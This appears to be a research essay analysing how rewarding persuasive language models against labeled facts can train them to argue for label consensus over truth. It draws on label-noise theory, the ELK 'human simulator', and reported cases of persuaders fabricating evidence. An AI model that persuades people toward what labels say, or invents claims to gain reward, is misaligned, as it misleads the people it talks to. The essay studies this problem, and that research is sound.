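# Persuasive AI models that learn to track label consensus instead of truth

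## What is a persuasive model rewarded for when its facts are labeled?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue a text from a very large body of writing. Developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a scoring rule gives the answer a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Training doesn't encourage anything the scoring rule leaves out.

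In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet talked with people taking a quiz for money and argued for particular answers. It was more persuasive than humans who had a financial incentive to persuade. Quiz accuracy rose when the model argued for right answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones.

Researchers have also deliberately used persuasive models to move people toward the truth. Costello and colleagues instructed a chatbot to answer people who believed conspiracy theories with counterarguments tailored to their reasons, and according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), this led to a large and durable drop in belief. The effect vanished when the chatbot had to persuade without counterevidence. In that study, the researchers chose the direction of persuasion and wrote it into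 the instructions. A developer who wants a model to learn to persuade people toward the truth has to build that direction into the reward, which is harder than writing it into instructions.

### Training a persuader

A persuader is a language model trained or instructed to change the beliefs of a listener, who may be a person or another model. In training, the persuader writes a message, the trainer measures the listener's belief before and after it, and the change becomes the reward. Experimenters have paid people in the same way. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), human persuaders earned one dollar for every twenty percentage points they moved their partner's belief in an assigned direction, up to five dollars.

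Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained small models this way, with another language model as the listener. After each exchange the listener rates its agreement with a claim $Q$ on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, and does the same for the opposite claim, $\neg Q$. The second question is there because language models sometimes agree with both. The two ratings combine into one agreement score between 0 and 1:

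$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s(Q) - s(\neg Q)}{8}$$

The persuasion reward then compares the score before and after the persuader's turn:

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{1 - S_{\text{before}}} & \text{if agreement rose or stayed level} \\[2ex] \dfrac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{before}}} & \text{if agreement fell} \end{cases}$$

A message that increases a listener's agreement receives a reward equal to the fraction of the remaining distance to full agreement that it covered, and one that backfires receives a penalty equal to the fraction of existing agreement that it removed. Moving a listener from 0.25 to 0.5 gives a reward of one third, while an equal step from 0.75 to 1 gives the full reward of 1, because Han and colleagues regard the last stretch as the hardest.

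*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), which describes another trained persuader, gives the reason for rewarding the change in belief rather than its final level. A reward for the level would credit the persuader with receptiveness that it did not create.

The complete ToMAP reward adds four smaller terms, each with a weight of one tenth, for output format, required tags, repetition and excessive length. None of these concerns truth, and although the prompt tells the persuader to leave out unverified information, no term in the reward checks whether it complied. A truth term would probably have been hard to apply, since the claims are controversial issues from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, and GPT-4o wrote a version of the claim for each side. Training with two added modules, which anticipate objections and estimate how firmly the listener holds them,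 raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average agreement shift from 11.8 to 17.5 points on a 100-point scale.

Other trained persuaders are also rewarded without regard to truth. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) score the persuader on the position the listener ends up taking, regardless of the true state of the world. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Their persuader plays the prosecutor and a second model plays a juror. The reward is the change in the juror's belief in conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, whether or not the defendant was guilty. Accuracy suffers under this pressure to persuade. Fabricated claims per game rose more than fourfold in training, and in the most persuasive conditions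 of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 29.7% of the AI's checkable claims were inaccurate.

In all of these numbers, "belief" means a model's reply when the trainer asks for its opinion. Han and colleagues had people read 100 conversations and guess the listener model's stated attitude, and they were right 78% of the time. That is decent evidence that the stated attitude fits the dialogue, but little evidence about whether a person would have been persuaded. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested this more directly, and every model it tested agreed only slightly with the record of what had persuaded people.

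### Adding a condition for truth

*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), written by Lukas Finnveden for Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, provides the motive for a different reward. Among other things, Finnveden wants developers to improve asymmetric persuasion, which is how capable an AI is at persuading people of true things relative to how capable it is at persuading them of anything. He wants this because it is typically better for people to be convinced of true things than of false ones. The obstacle, he says, is that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true, and training tends to improve what developers can measure.

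Evidence is mixed on whether true claims are easier to argue for, which would push a good persuader toward the truth. In 2024, Finnveden cited one evaluation in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from four experiments with reasoning questions that had objectively correct answers. Arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already very confident in their own answer, and it made no difference when the advice simply stated the answer. People who received no feedback on their answers followed a consistently wrong advisor 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time.

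So the truth condition has to go into the reward. The obvious way to do this is to collect claims, record for each whether it is true or false, and reward only belief change in the recorded direction. (The Forethought essay does not itself propose this reward, but it is a short step from asymmetric persuasion.) Write $b$ for the listener's probability that the claim is true, and let the label $\ell$ be $+1$ for "true" and $-1$ for "false". Then

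$$r = \ell \,(b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}})$$

Talking someone out of a claim labeled false counts here as moving them toward its negation. The trainer would like to use the same expression with the actual truth value $t$ in place of the label $\ell$. The two rewards are identical when $\ell = t$, but when the label is wrong each is the negative of the other, so the persuader loses reward for every point by which it makes the listener more accurate.

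If the trainer tells the persuader which side is labeled "true", the persuader has nothing to find out and learns to argue for whatever side it receives, as ToMAP does, but with a more carefully chosen list of claims. To learn anything about which claims deserve support, it has to choose a side without seeing the label. The reward then provably favors a good forecast of $\ell$, the label recorded in the dataset.

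### From the fact to the label

A label is the recorded verdict, such as "true", "false" or a reference answer, used to determine a model's reward. Researchers often call it "ground truth", a term that hides the several steps between a fact and its label. For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, determine "ground-truth correctness" in mathematics by comparing a model's final answer with a stored reference answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same comparison, rewarding a model's own sampled answers when they match a reference answer or pass a check. Treating the label as the truth is usually harmless for well-made mathematics problems, but labels for claims about the world have more room to differ from the facts.

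An invented example is the claim "Lake Orrin is more than 200 meters deep." The claim is true, because the lake is 212 meters deep at its deepest point. The sources are wrong, because an old survey with a weighted line missed the deepest trench and gave 188 meters, and publishers of reference books have copied that figure ever since. The labeler, which is the person or model that records a verdict on the claim, competently checks one of those books and stores the label "false". A persuader that raises a listener's belief in the claim from 0.4 to 0.7 then receives a reward of −0.3, even though it has brought the listener closer to the truth.

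The error could have come from somewhere other than the survey. If a new dam lowers the lake to 195 meters, a "true" label that was once correct becomes wrong. A labeler with an accurate book might read "more than" as "less than", or might skip the book and enter what everyone believes. Correct labels can end up beside the wrong claims if a spreadsheet column slips down by one row, and the program that compares answers might reject "212 m" because the key contains "212 meters".

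Label errors matter most for training when a model can learn to predict them. A slipped row produces random label error, which no one could predict from the content of the claim. The copied survey produces systematic label error, which follows a pattern, such as a shared misconception or an outdated view. A model trained on the same reference books can learn that pattern easily, because it only has to choose the figure that the books repeat.

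The label consensus is what the labelers or sources behind a dataset agree on, whether or not it is true. For Lake Orrin, the consensus is 188 meters, and hiring three more labelers will not change it if they all consult the same book.

### Label-tracking, lying and flattery

A persuader is truth-tracking if it answers or persuades according to what is true, even where the label is wrong. It is label-tracking if it answers or persuades according to what the label is likely to be. Both terms describe how the model's output varies, without implying an intention. The two kinds of persuader may give the same output on every correctly labeled claim, so a high reward can't distinguish them. A case like Lake Orrin can, because its label is wrong. To use such a case, an experimenter needs clean labels, which have been re-checked carefully enough to stand in for the truth.

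A persuader that tracks labels is not necessarily lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* points out that lying requires believing that the claim one defends is false, not just defending an incorrect claim. A persuader that argues for a depth of 188 meters may not represent any other figure internally. If its internal states distinguish the correct depth from the popular one but its messages follow the popular one, it comes much closer to lying. Some researchers look for such an internal distinction with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones.

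Wei and colleagues have evidence that a model can use false claims to persuade without knowing they are false. They collected claims that their trained prosecutors had fabricated, then asked the same models whether each claim was an accurate fact about the case. Later checkpoints mistook more of the fabrications for real evidence than earlier ones did, and the errors were more frequent when the model answered in the role of prosecutor. Persuasion training had apparently made the models worse at recognizing their own fabrications. Extra training made them almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they still used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

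A flattering model adapts to its listener, whereas a label-tracking model follows the verdicts of labelers who are not in the conversation. Its claims therefore change with the reference book behind the dataset, not with the listener. Merely agreeing with the listener would also earn nothing under a reward for belief change, since the listener's beliefs would stay the same. But a model could well use flattery to get a listener to accept the label consensus, since Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with persuaders' success.

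### The nearest published systems

A literature search found no persuasive model trained with exactly this reward, which counts belief change only in the labeled direction. The search was not exhaustive, and an unpublished system may exist. Some related systems share parts of this setup.

*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) concerns models that judge which of two images people prefer. Part of the reward is the probability, above one half, that a frozen second model assigns to the labeled winner after reading the first model's reasoning. The first model is therefore rewarded for convincing the second of the label, but the label records a preference, and the second model's initial belief doesn't affect the reward. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) train several models that discuss a question together. One version of their reward credits a model for the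 whole group's later answers, which a verifier scores by estimating whether each is correct. A model can thus gain by steering the others toward answers that the verifier scores highly.

In a later variant, Wei and colleagues tried subtracting 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each kind of misaligned tactic it used, such as inventing evidence. This penalty applies only to tactics, so a prosecutor that avoided all eleven on the list could still get the full reward for convicting an innocent defendant.

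The closest match is a side experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They froze a model that solves math problems and trained a critic to comment on its solutions. In a setup called B-convince, the critic is rewarded when the verdict of a weaker, frozen judge model matches the reference answer, so it has to support correct solutions and refute incorrect ones. The experiment includes a stored label, an argument and a listener, but the reward is for the judge's verdict, not for a change in its belief.

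The critic's reward rose, but slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's signal was too noisy or that the judge changed its first assessment too rarely. In a companion run, the critic only had to classify each solution as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They warn that the two reward curves are not directly comparable. Still, the model could evidently predict the stored verdict, and the difficulty was getting the judge to accept it.

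## Why can predicting the label earn more reward than finding the truth?

A persuader that must pick a side before seeing the label can use what it has learned about the subject and about the people who write the labels. Given everything the model knows, let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true and $q$ the probability that its label is "true". Suppose the claim is that Lake Orrin is more than 200 meters deep, and the model's training text included old reference books that give a shallower depth and one recent sonar survey that supports the claim. The model might reasonably put $p$ at 0.9 and $q$ at 0.05, because the survey is convincing but the labelers use the books. A reward computed from labels depends only on $q$, so the model can expect more reward for arguing that the claim is false, even though it has good reason to think the claim is true. Without the survey, both probabilities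 would be low, and the model would argue for the wrong side under any reward.

### The expected reward

Let $L$ be 1 if the label is "true" and 0 if it is "false", so that the $\ell$ of the earlier formula equals $2L - 1$. A message that changes the listener's belief by $\Delta$ earns $(2L-1)\Delta$. Since the persuader writes the message without seeing $L$, the best it can do is maximize the average:

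$$\mathbb{E}[r] = (2q - 1)\,\Delta$$

The expected reward is positive when the persuader raises belief and $q$ is above one half, or lowers belief and $q$ is below one half. The formula does not include $p$, the probability of truth. At Lake Orrin, raising the listener's belief by 0.3 has an expected reward of $(0.1 - 1) \times 0.3 = -0.27$, and lowering it by 0.3 has one of $+0.27$. If the trainer could use the truth value, the expected reward would be $(2p-1)\Delta$, and raising the belief by 0.3 would earn $+0.24$.

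This reward has another defect, which has nothing to do with wrong labels. It grows in proportion to $\Delta$, so the best policy is always to push as far as possible. A claim with $q = 0.51$ calls for complete conviction. A trainer who dislikes this can score the listener's final belief by its squared distance from the label:

$$r = -(b_{\text{after}} - L)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r] = -(b_{\text{after}} - q)^2 - q(1-q)$$

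The persuader can't affect the last term, so it earns the most reward by bringing the listener to exactly $b_{\text{after}} = q$. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when the best report is the true probability of the outcome. Here the outcome is the label, so under the improved reward the listener ends up with well-calibrated expectations about a dataset's labels. In the Lake Orrin example, the reward is highest when the listener is 5% confident that the lake is deeper than 200 meters.

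### Random errors leave the best side unchanged

Wrong labels do not always do this kind of damage. Suppose every label has the same probability $e$ of being wrong, whatever the claim. A "true" label then comes either from a true claim with a correct label or from a false claim with a wrong one:

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

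When $e$ is below one half, the factor $1-2e$ is positive, so $q$ lies on the same side of one half as $p$. For example, if 10% of labels are wrong and $p = 0.8$, then $q = 0.74$. A persuader rewarded for belief change argues for the same side as it would with perfect labels, but earns a fifth less on average. Under the squared-error reward, the listener ends at 0.74 instead of 0.8, which is slightly underconfident but still on the correct side of one half.

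This is an old result in learning theory. Angluin and Laird introduced the error model in 1988. *Label Noise* (2024) uses "immunity" to mean that a learner can ignore the errors and, with enough data, still find the best rule for the true labels.

Immunity weakens once labelers make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues worked out this case in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Let $a$ be the probability that a true claim gets the label "false" and $c$ the probability that a false claim gets the label "true", with $a + c < 1$. The label is then more likely "true" than "false" only if

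$$p > \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - c}{1 - a - c}$$

With equal error rates, the right-hand side is one half, as before. But if cautious labelers enter "false" whenever they can't find a source, the rates might be $a = 0.3$ and $c = 0.02$, which raises the threshold to about 0.71. A persuader facing a claim with $p = 0.65$ would then do best to argue against it, although the claim is probably true. It would still do best to argue for claims it has strong grounds to accept, since at $p = 1$ the label is "true" 70% of the time. Natarajan and colleagues also showed how to reweight the training to undo the shift, provided the trainer knows the two rates or can tune for them.

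### A recognizable group of wrong labels

To turn the best side around on a claim that is certainly true, the error rate for that kind of claim has to exceed one half. The average error rate of the dataset has no bearing on this. What counts is the error rate $e(x)$ among the claims that the model cannot tell apart from claim $x$. Taking $e(x)$ to be the same for true and false claims within such a group,

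$$q(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} = \bigl(1 - 2e(x)\bigr)\left(p(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

and the sign flips wherever $e(x) > \tfrac{1}{2}$.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims have wrong labels. Thirty of these errors are random. The other twenty cover every claim in a recognizable group, such as the depths of lakes listed in the same old survey. One persuader is a perfect truth-tracker, and the other is a label-tracker that has the same knowledge and also knows about the survey.

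| Kind of claim | Number | Labels the truth-tracker matches | Labels the label-tracker matches | Claims the label-tracker gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labeled | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Mislabeled at random | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| In the group, all mislabeled | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 970 | 980 |

The label-tracker matches 970 labels and the truth-tracker only 950, although the truth-tracker is right on all 1,000 claims and the label-tracker on 980. Neither can predict the thirty slips unless it is trained repeatedly on the same claims and memorizes their labels. If each persuader moves its listener by 0.3 on every claim, the truth-tracker earns a total reward of $(950 - 50) \times 0.3 = 270$ and the label-tracker earns $(970 - 30) \times 0.3 = 282$. A developer who tested both on held-out claims whose labels had the same kinds of errors would measure 95%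 accuracy for the truth-tracker and 97% for the label-tracker, and would probably keep the label-tracker.

A model gains by arguing for wrong labels only if it can pick out a group of claims where most labels are wrong. Suppose a weaker model can't separate the twenty mislabeled lakes from forty correctly labeled ones. Arguing for the truth is still the better policy for that group, since it matches forty of the sixty labels. A stronger model might narrow the group to thirty lakes, twenty of them mislabeled. Arguing for the false answer on all thirty then matches twenty labels, while arguing for the truth matches only ten. Better knowledge of how a dataset was made can therefore make a persuader less accurate about the world, even as it gets better at its task.

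The factor $1 - 2e$ also turns up in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed training in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer earns 0 or 1, and answers that beat the group's average become more likely. If $u$ is the probability of a wrong answer, their equation for how it changes over training is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(u)}\,u^2(1-u)^2$$

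where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(u)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. $J$ is the share of right answers that earn the reward minus the share of wrong answers that earn it. For true-or-false claims with error rate $e$, these shares are $1-e$ and $e$, so $J = 1 - 2e$. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, though more slowly than with clean rewards. When $J$ is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python under artificially corrupted rewards.

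$J$ is 0.9 across all 1,000 claims but −1 within the group of twenty lake claims. The equation describes one prompt at a time, so a high $J$ on the other claims doesn't change the result for the lake claims. In a real model, all prompts share the same parameters, so what the model learns from the other 980 claims may or may not carry over to the lake claims.

The reward a persuader can gain this way is at least limited. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. It found the worst outcomes where a model could produce the error itself, for example when the judge was another language model that would approve an answer consisting of a single colon. A model can put a colon in every answer, but a wrong label applies only to a particular claim, and the persuader does not choose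 its claims. In the example, it can therefore gain extra reward on at most the twenty lakes.

### Human judges under the same incentive

People have faced this incentive too. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had human judges decide reading comprehension questions about stories that they hadn't read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could reveal short quotations from it. The researchers told the judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Each judge's score was

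$$S = \log_2 (\text{probability given to the marked answer}) - 0.05\,t$$

where $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The researchers ranked the judges by average score and asked them to maximize it, although the hourly pay was the same whatever the score.

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, so a judge does best by reporting the probability that the writer marked each answer as correct. Suppose a judge is 70% sure that answer A is correct, but 80% sure that the writer marked B because the writer likely made a mistake. Ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, reporting 80% for B has an expected score of −0.72. Reporting 70% for A has an expected score of −1.49, which is worse than the −1 the judge would get for reporting 50% for each.

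Some of the questions Michael and colleagues used were arguable or contained mistakes. In those cases, they write, debates "reduce to judgments about the data generating process", meaning what the question writer had in mind and what errors the writer might have made. They explained this process to all debaters and judges, since nobody could do well without knowing it. They also point out that a deployed system would be in a different position. A user who asks an ambiguous question has a purpose, and no writer has marked an answer in advance.

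In surveys after the debates, debaters rated the marked answer as totally ambiguous or arguable 10% of the time and as more or less incorrect another 3% of the time. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that a perfect judge would match the marked answer about 92.5% of the time. They added that the real ceiling might be higher, because debaters may have guessed the intended answer even where they thought it was wrong, and they give a transcript of one such debate. Among the human debates that judges got "wrong", 13% involved a question with a false premise or a marked answer that was plainly incorrect. The researchers did not count how often judges knowingly chose the marked answer over the true one, so the study is much better evidence that the incentive existed than that judges acted on it. Judges could act on it without being dishonest, since their task was to guess the marked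 answer.

### Why more labels do not reveal the error

In general, even a clever learner can't identify and correct the bad labels, no matter how many claims and labels it is given, because different combinations of truth and error produce identical data.

Suppose labelers mark 20% of some recognizable group of claims as "true". Perhaps all the claims are false and one label in five is wrong. Perhaps a fifth of the claims are true and the labels are perfect. It is also possible that every claim is true and four labels in five are wrong. All of these give the same frequency of "true" labels, and collecting ten times as many labels would only measure the 20% more precisely. More generally, take any account of the world with truth probabilities $p(x)$ and error rates $e(x)$, and replace them with $1 - p(x)$ and $1 - e(x)$. The formula for $q(x)$ returns the same value for every claim:

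$$(1-e) + \bigl(1 - 2(1-e)\bigr)(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

The dataset is the same whether Lake Orrin is shallow and the books are right, or the lake is deep and the books are wrong.

Assuming that labelers are right more often than not rules out the mirror image if the error rate is the same everywhere, but that assumption is false for the lakes. Even where errors don't depend on the content of the claim, the assumption may not be enough. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) lets the error rate differ only between true and false claims and requires the two rates to sum to less than one. It proves that labels alone still don't determine the best classifier for the truth, except when the two classes are exactly equal in size.

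Suppose a trainer knows that 60% of claims are true and that labelers mark 50% of claims "true". Labelers might never mark a false claim "true" and miss about 17% of the true ones. Or they might mark 25% of false claims "true" and miss about 33% of the true ones. Now take a kind of claim that labelers mark "true" 44% of the time. The probability that such a claim is true is 0.53 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. The best side to argue for therefore depends on which case applies, and the trainer can't tell that from the labels.

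The difficulty goes away when there are equal numbers of true and false claims, because the right cutoff is then the overall share of "true" labels. A trainer could arrange this by having labelers judge every claim and its negation separately, since exactly one of each pair is true. This would not help in the Lake Orrin case, where the same book is wrong about both the claim and its negation.

When the error rate varies from claim to claim, the guarantees are even weaker. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee an excess error smaller than a constant multiple of the average error rate in the labels. Fitting the labels already achieves the best possible guarantee of this kind. Some error may therefore remain, but the worst case shrinks as fewer claims are mislabeled.

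Only information from outside the single column of labels can break the tie. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) shows that several labels per item can be enough. With $C$ possible classes, the truth becomes identifiable from $2C - 1$ labels per item, which is three for true-or-false claims. However, the proof assumes that the labels on an item are drawn independently, so it doesn't cover labelers who share a reference book. Clean labels for some of the claims would also help, as would independent evidence such as the sonar survey. A large language model has usually been trained on much evidence of this kind before it is trained to persuade. The mathematics doesn't determine whether persuasion training will draw on what the model learned about the lake or about the labelers.

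### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known treatment of this problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Humans train the reporter on the answers they give after watching the video.

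A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor can only forecast the video correctly if its internal state somehow reflects the trick, so the information is there for a reporter to use. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce:

- The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into words. It reports the theft.
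- The human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. It reports that the diamond is safe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer to every question that the humans answer correctly. When the humans get a question wrong, only the human simulator matches the training answer, so a single human mistake is enough for training to favor the human simulator, according to the report. A truth-tracking persuader corresponds to the direct translator, and a label-tracking one corresponds to a human simulator whose human has a reference book instead of a video.

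Christiano and colleagues nevertheless set aside mistakes in the data for most of the report. They are more worried that training would find the human simulator even with perfect data. If both reporters score equally well, which one training produces depends on the procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others with the same score. Many procedures favor simpler solutions, so much of the argument is about which reporter is simpler.

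For a large enough predictor, the simulator is simpler than the direct translator. The simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, but that model stays the same size as the predictor grows. The direct translator needs only a sort of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, but the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's way of representing the world moves away from ours. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, even "How many people are in the room?" needs a long chain of definitions.

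Rewarding speed gives the translator a better chance, because it can reuse the predictor's conclusion about where the diamond is, while the simulator has to reason from the video to a human conclusion. The advantage disappears if the training questions are easy enough for the simulated human to answer quickly. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen dataset could still make direct translation the faster option. A later proposal was to favor reporters whose answers are hard to predict, on the theory that reality varies more than human impressions of it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* counters that a human simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to vary its answers.

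In one respect, a persuasive language model is more at risk of learning to predict labels than the vault system is. It was first trained to predict text that people wrote, so it already has a model of what people write that it can reuse. Christiano and colleagues discuss this kind of reuse in an appendix but don't focus on it, because they think training could favor the simulator without it. For labeled facts, reuse may well be the most relevant version of the problem.

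### Whether a small reward gap is enough

Training may not produce the policy that earns the most reward, because it adjusts a model step by step from where it starts. In the example of 1,000 claims, the label-tracker's total reward is only about 4% higher than the truth-tracker's. A truth-tracker that moved its listeners by 0.313 per claim instead of 0.3 would make up the difference. The incentive to track labels would remain, since a persuader can improve its arguments and its guesses about labels at the same time, but early in training it may have much more reward to gain from arguing better.

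Christiano and colleagues also concede that a training method that favored the direct translator when the data was perfect would still favor it if the data contained a small amount of error. This margin of error, as they call it, depends on how much data the method needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, they think the method can tolerate error rates significantly below 1 in 10,000. The twenty lakes are 1 claim in 50, a much higher rate. That comparison probably overstates the danger, because their report deliberately considers the worst case and reporters trained without a head start. They say that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives data errors more weight than they do and seems to regard them as the central obstacle for sufficiently powerful AI.

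*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) makes the optimistic case that a strong pretrained model already has good internal representations of many tasks, so the labels only have to bring out what it already knows. On this view, 950 correct labels are enough for the model to learn to say what is true, a rule it can already follow, and the twenty lakes are too few to teach it a different rule. At OpenAI, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on the flawed labels of weaker ones. The strong models consistently did better than their supervisors, but well short of what correct labels achieved.

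The equation of Rad and colleagues also implies a limit on reinforcement learning. An answer that the model never produces can't earn a reward, so its probability stays at zero. A persuader that always argued for 212 meters would never learn that 188 earns more reward. In practice, this limit offers little protection for true-or-false claims, because there are only two sides and most models will occasionally argue the other one.

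A third persuader, between the two in the table, is also possible. A truth-tracker could learn a single exception, "for lakes in the old survey, give the old figure", and otherwise keep tracking the truth. It would match the same 970 labels as the label-tracker and earn the same reward, so the reward on the original 1,000 claims gives no reason to expect one over the other. They would differ only on new subjects. If a popular figure for the length of a river were wrong, the label-tracker would argue for it, and the truth-tracker with the lake exception would argue against it. This difference matters a lot to a developer, who would have twenty wrong beliefs to fix in the truth-tracker but a general habit of predicting the label to fix in the label-tracker.

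Burns and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about the optimistic case, which they call imitation saliency. Their strong models may have had no ready-made features for imitating a small language model's errors, which would make those errors unusually easy to avoid. Human errors may be harder to avoid, because future models will probably have detailed representations of how people behave. A persuader trained on labeled facts has probably already encountered many of the labelers' errors in published text, so those errors may be among the easiest to imitate.

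## How often are labeled facts wrong, outdated or disputed?

In the example of 1,000 claims, 5% of the labels were wrong, and 40% of those errors followed a pattern that a model could learn. Audits of real datasets show fairly well how many labels are wrong, but much less well how many of the errors a model could learn to predict. This is because auditors often look for errors by checking the labels that strong models disagree with. If the models make the same mistake as the labelers, they agree with the wrong label, and the auditors don't check it.

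### An early audit of multiple-choice questions

MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students helped to gather from free online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-check 5,700 of the questions, 100 from each subject. The experts judged whether each question and its options were clear, then checked whether exactly one option was correct and matched the recorded answer, consulting the original source where they could find it. More than 9% of the re-checked questions had some kind of error. From this sample, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have errors.

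Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the checked questions. About 30% of the virology questions had a wrong recorded answer, about 15% were unclear, and most of the other flawed questions had no correct option or more than one. Many of the questions with wrong answers were easy, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when the questions were copied from a textbook. Such errors can't be predicted from a question's content, and models evidently didn't predict them. Ten leading models of the time matched only 55% to 60% of the virology labels, but 86% to 93% of the labels on error-free questions.

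In professional law and formal logic, the models' scores on faulty questions were similar to or higher than their scores on the other questions. Gema and colleagues reason that a model shouldn't be able to arrive at a wrong reference answer, so this may be evidence that the models had memorized the questions during training. That inference is weak for the law questions, because many of them assume United States law without stating it, and a model that makes the same assumption will match the answer key without having seen it. Memorization is a better explanation in formal logic, where $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ is marked correct in one answer key and the equivalent $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$ is marked wrong. Researchers have since used corrected labels to test for memorization more directly.

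MMLU is now mostly of historical interest. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), language models answer more than 90% of its questions correctly. At that level, errors in the benchmark itself may account for a good part of the answers still marked wrong.

Exam questions also differ from the material that a persuader would argue about. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets that are closer to it, with labels that record whether a text agrees with a source passage. Four language models relabeled 160 examples from each dataset. When their combined verdict differed from the label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing the label or the verdict. They found wrong labels in 6.2% of the paraphrases, 8.1% of the fact-verification claims, 16.9% of the summaries and 21.2%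 of the dialogue replies. For example, the statement that Hillary Clinton was the nominee in 2016 was labeled as inconsistent with its source passage, although the passage says she was.

These rates are probably too low. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so a mistake the models shared with the labelers counted as correct.

### Finding errors from the answers of many models

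Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied a more refined version of the same idea to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Item response theory comes from human testing, where it relates a person's ability to the chance of a correct answer. Land and Bikel used 114 language models in place of people. The probability that a model with ability $\theta$ matches the reference answer is

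$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\bigl(a(\theta - b)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The item's difficulty is $b$, and $a$ is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The floor $c$ allows for guessing. The ceiling $d$ is the probability that even an arbitrarily strong model matches the reference answer, and it is close to 1 for a sound item.

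To look for a wrong label, Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. They then compare how well the two curves explain the answers:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d = 0) - \ell(d = 1)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood of the models' answers. A positive $\Delta\ell$ means that agreement with the label falls as models get stronger, as we would expect if the label is wrong and the strong models are right.

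After removing items that were uninformative for the fit, Land and Bikel found a positive score for 874 of the remaining 19,164. Of these 874, 81% were mislabeled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 highest-scoring items, 95% of the labels that could be called right or wrong were wrong. However, GPT-5.4 classified the labels as right or wrong based on the judgments of several strong models, so the 95% measures agreement among models more than agreement with experts.

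Reading through the flagged items by hand, Land and Bikel found three sources of error:

- Most often, a mechanical rule had produced the label. In one pair of answers about business etiquette in Japan, the label favors the one that says women are expected to take the lead in meetings, apparently because an older automatic judge liked long answers.
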